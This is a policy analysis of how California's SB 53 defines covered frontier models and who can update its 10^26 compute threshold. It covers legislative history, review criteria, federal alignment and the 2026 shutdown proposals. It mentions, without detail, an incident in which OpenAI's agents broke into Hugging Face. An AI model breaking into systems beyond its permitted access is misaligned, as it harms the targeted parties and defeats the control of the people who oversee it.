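Arnold and Bernardo answer three objections to letting an agency update a law's scope. One is that it creates uncertainty for companies, since a developer planning a large training run needs to know which rules will apply. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at predictable intervals, with a set procedure, consistent timelines and advance notice.

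Legislators worry about overreach, for example that an agency will use a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. A purpose clause can prevent this by stating what future updates may cover. One sample clause would limit updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain, or that substantially increase the risk of a particular harm. Another would tell the regulator to aim to exclude models it is confident pose little or no material risk.

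State agencies may lack the knowledge or staff to do the job, so Arnold and Bernardo propose choosing a competent agency and giving it data, money and access to experts. They also want the agency to be able to act between scheduled reviews when necessary.

That last suggestion conflicts with the promise of predictability. If a company starts a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in March, below the threshold, and the agency lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^25 in June, the company would have to meet duties it had not planned for. An agency could avoid most of the problem by applying the new figure only to runs that started after the change, but the new figure would then not cover a dangerous model already in training.

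### The power that the Legislature removed

The 8 July 2025 text of SB 53 made the Attorney General responsible for updating the threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an Attorney General regulation would define who was covered from 1 January 2027, and the original 10^26 definition would stay in force until that regulation existed. The committee's summary did not limit the regulation to a count of operations, so the Attorney General could apparently have replaced the metric as well as the number.

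The power had limits like those Arnold and Bernardo had recommended. The definition had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. The Attorney General had to consider listed factors and consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. If developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal, but could not cover those developers without the Legislature's permission.

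The Assembly removed this power in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The final law keeps the yearly schedule and most of the criteria, but the department that follows them now only gives advice.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Government Operations Agency | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
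| What the reviewer can change without a new statute | The compute figures, but not the cost floor | The definition of a covered developer, within limits | Nothing |
| If the reviewer does nothing | The original figures stay | The 10^26 definition stays | The 10^26 definition stays |

The difference in speed could be a year. Suppose strong evidence appears in February 2027 that models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations have reached the frontier. The department's next report is due on 1 January 2028. SB 53 was introduced one January and took effect the next, so a bill on that schedule would move the threshold on 1 January 2029, 23 months after the evidence appeared. The Attorney General could have adopted a new definition by 1 January 2028, after 11 months.

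Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in February 2027 would take about 1.9 × 10^25 after 11 months and 3.2 × 10^24 after 23. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, it would take about 3.7 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25. The Legislature is not obliged to act, but it could do so sooner, since it does not have to wait for a report. An urgency bill can take effect immediately if two thirds of each house support it.

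There is a reasonable case for keeping the decision with the Legislature. Changing the threshold changes which companies face legal duties and fines, and legislators answer to voters for that. Keeping the power also removes the worry about agency overreach. But every update has to survive the same lobbying as the original bill. A bill to lower the threshold could gain exemptions as it moves through the Legislature, as SB 53 did between July and September 2025, and leave the law with more exemptions than before.

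### What the department must consider

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* tells the department to review three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are well resourced. In making recommendations, the department has to take five things into account:

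1. similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations, aligning with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as SB 53's purposes allow;
2. input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
3. whether a person can tell before starting to train or deploy a model that the definition will apply, with earlier answers preferred;
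4. how complex it is to work out who or what is covered, with simpler answers preferred;
5. whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three closely match the working group's tests of determination time, measurability and external verifiability, and the fifth uses the same term. The fourth matches least closely, because a quantity can be easy to measure and still leave coverage unclear. Under SB 53's counting rule, for example, lawyers can dispute whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original, even when everyone knows the figure. A simpler definition would specify whose compute counts.

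The third factor leaves some room for capability tests. A developer can't know a test result before training but can know one before release, and the wording mentions both. Hooker's proposed yearly ranking of models would do worse on this factor. The existing threshold does well on early warning and fairly well on simplicity. It does poorly on outside checking, mainly because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute. Requiring them to do so would help more than changing the threshold, but the department's task is to recommend changes to definitions.

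None of the five factors covers how closely a definition tracks risk, a criterion Arnold and Bernardo had wanted the working group to add to its own list. A threshold based on headcount would do well on early warning, simplicity and verification, though headcount is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The department must keep the law's purposes in view, which would rule out a headcount threshold. Even so, those three factors reward convenience and will tend to favor compute over capability tests. The committee had a broader review in mind. It wrote that recommendations could go beyond raw compute or revenue and use criteria based on model capabilities.

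The purposes in the section also concern only frontier models. Arnold and Bernardo's sample clause would have let an update cover a model that was not among the most advanced if the model substantially increased the risk of a specified harm. SB 53 has no such alternative. If a cheap model two years behind the leaders could help someone make a pathogen, the department would struggle to recommend covering it as a model "at the frontier". The July text at least required the Attorney General to bring such a case to the Legislature, but section 22757.14 has no equivalent duty. The review can therefore recommend a better measure than compute for identifying frontier models, but it is badly placed to recommend covering models based on how dangerous they are.

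### Federal and other definitions

The duty to align with federal definitions is stronger than the one in the July text, which only required the Attorney General to consider federal thresholds. If Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 operations, the department would have to recommend that figure unless it conflicted with SB 53's purposes. The department might find a conflict if most leading models were below 10^27, since the California definition is meant to cover models at the frontier. The Legislature could reject the recommendation either way.

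California seems to have no federal definition to align with now that President Biden's executive order is no longer in force. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported in September that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents and that President Trump had rejected calls for new regulation.

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would bypass the Department of Technology. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in June 2025 would have made California's choice of threshold largely irrelevant. SB 53 also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate, by regulation, a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict as SB 53, so that developers can comply by following it. The office can therefore change how companies comply without a new statute, but the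 department can only recommend changes to which companies are covered, and the Legislature must enact them.

The first factor doesn't clearly cover the laws of other countries, and it doesn't mention other states. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is not quite an "international standard" because it is the law of another jurisdiction, although the committee described the factor loosely enough to include it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a flexible scope would help keep state rules consistent until there is a federal law. Its clearest example of inconsistency is a Michigan bill that uses only spending, not compute, with one test of $100 million over the past year and another of $5 million for a single model. New York, its other example, has since taken its definition of covered models from California. The department could still consider other states'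 laws as recent developments, but it has no duty to align with them.

### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected public input through an online form, open to anyone, with a space for each of the three definitions. It said it would review only responses received before 1 June 2026. It reserved the right to publish responses with their senders' names, but none appear to be public. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and showed none filed by August 2026.

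The form told people not to include confidential or proprietary information, which is sensible for responses that may become public, but companies may treat their training compute as a secret. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report it to the state either. The department therefore has to rely mostly on outside estimates to judge whether 10^26 still identifies frontier models, and those estimates are least useful for models close to the threshold.

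The deadline also fell about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The department can consider the attack because it must assess recent evidence, but people who wrote to it by June could not address the attack in their comments. If the Legislature acted on the first report on the same schedule as SB 53, a new definition would take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the form closed.

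The state will have little other evidence to help it. Starting in January 2027, when the department's first report is due, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, anonymized and aggregated. The summaries won't show whether the models involved in critical incidents were near 10^26 or far above it, and developers don't have to report incidents with models below it.

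### New proposals for 2027

California's AI legislation in 2026 dealt mainly with oversight and did not change the threshold. Besides SB 813, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. As CBS News describes them, neither law changes SB 53's definitions.

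On 18 September, Newsom ordered state officials to convene experts and recommend further changes to AI safety law within two months. Random Lengths News reports that he asked them to update the definition of a critical safety incident to include events such as the Hugging Face attack. As reported, the order included no similar request about the definition of a frontier model.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting proposals on 18 November. They would greatly expand developers' obligations. The state would set mandatory safety standards, independent bodies would test models during training and after release, and officials could order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous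 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives a longer list, including a duty to disclose how much computing power developers use to automate AI research. Neither account mentions a change to the 10^26 threshold or the $500 million revenue test.

The accounts differ on who would be covered. The governor's announcement promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, says they would apply to major developers of advanced models. UA.News adds that the recommendations are not binding and need legislation, so the bills will have to define who is covered. Reusing SB 53's definitions would be easy but risky. A crude threshold is tolerable in SB 53 because developers who cross it mainly have to publish and report information. If crossing it also brought continuous outside testing and a possible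 shutdown order, the threshold would place a much heavier burden on the developer of a harmless model that crossed it, and the state could not use its strongest powers on a dangerous model that fell below it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California faces as it begins to implement SB 53. Officials can make some choices of that kind, such as how to treat fine-tuned models when they enforce the law, but they cannot change its two main numbers.

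The timing gives the department's first report a chance to influence legislation. CalMatters reports that legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, less than a month before the report is due. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The priorities he named to CalMatters were incident reporting and shutdown authority, so somebody else would probably have to raise the question of scope. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will not be in Sacramento to do so because he has won a seat in Congress. He has pledged to introduce AI safety regulation there, and if that became law with its own definition of a frontier model, the department would have a federal definition to align with.
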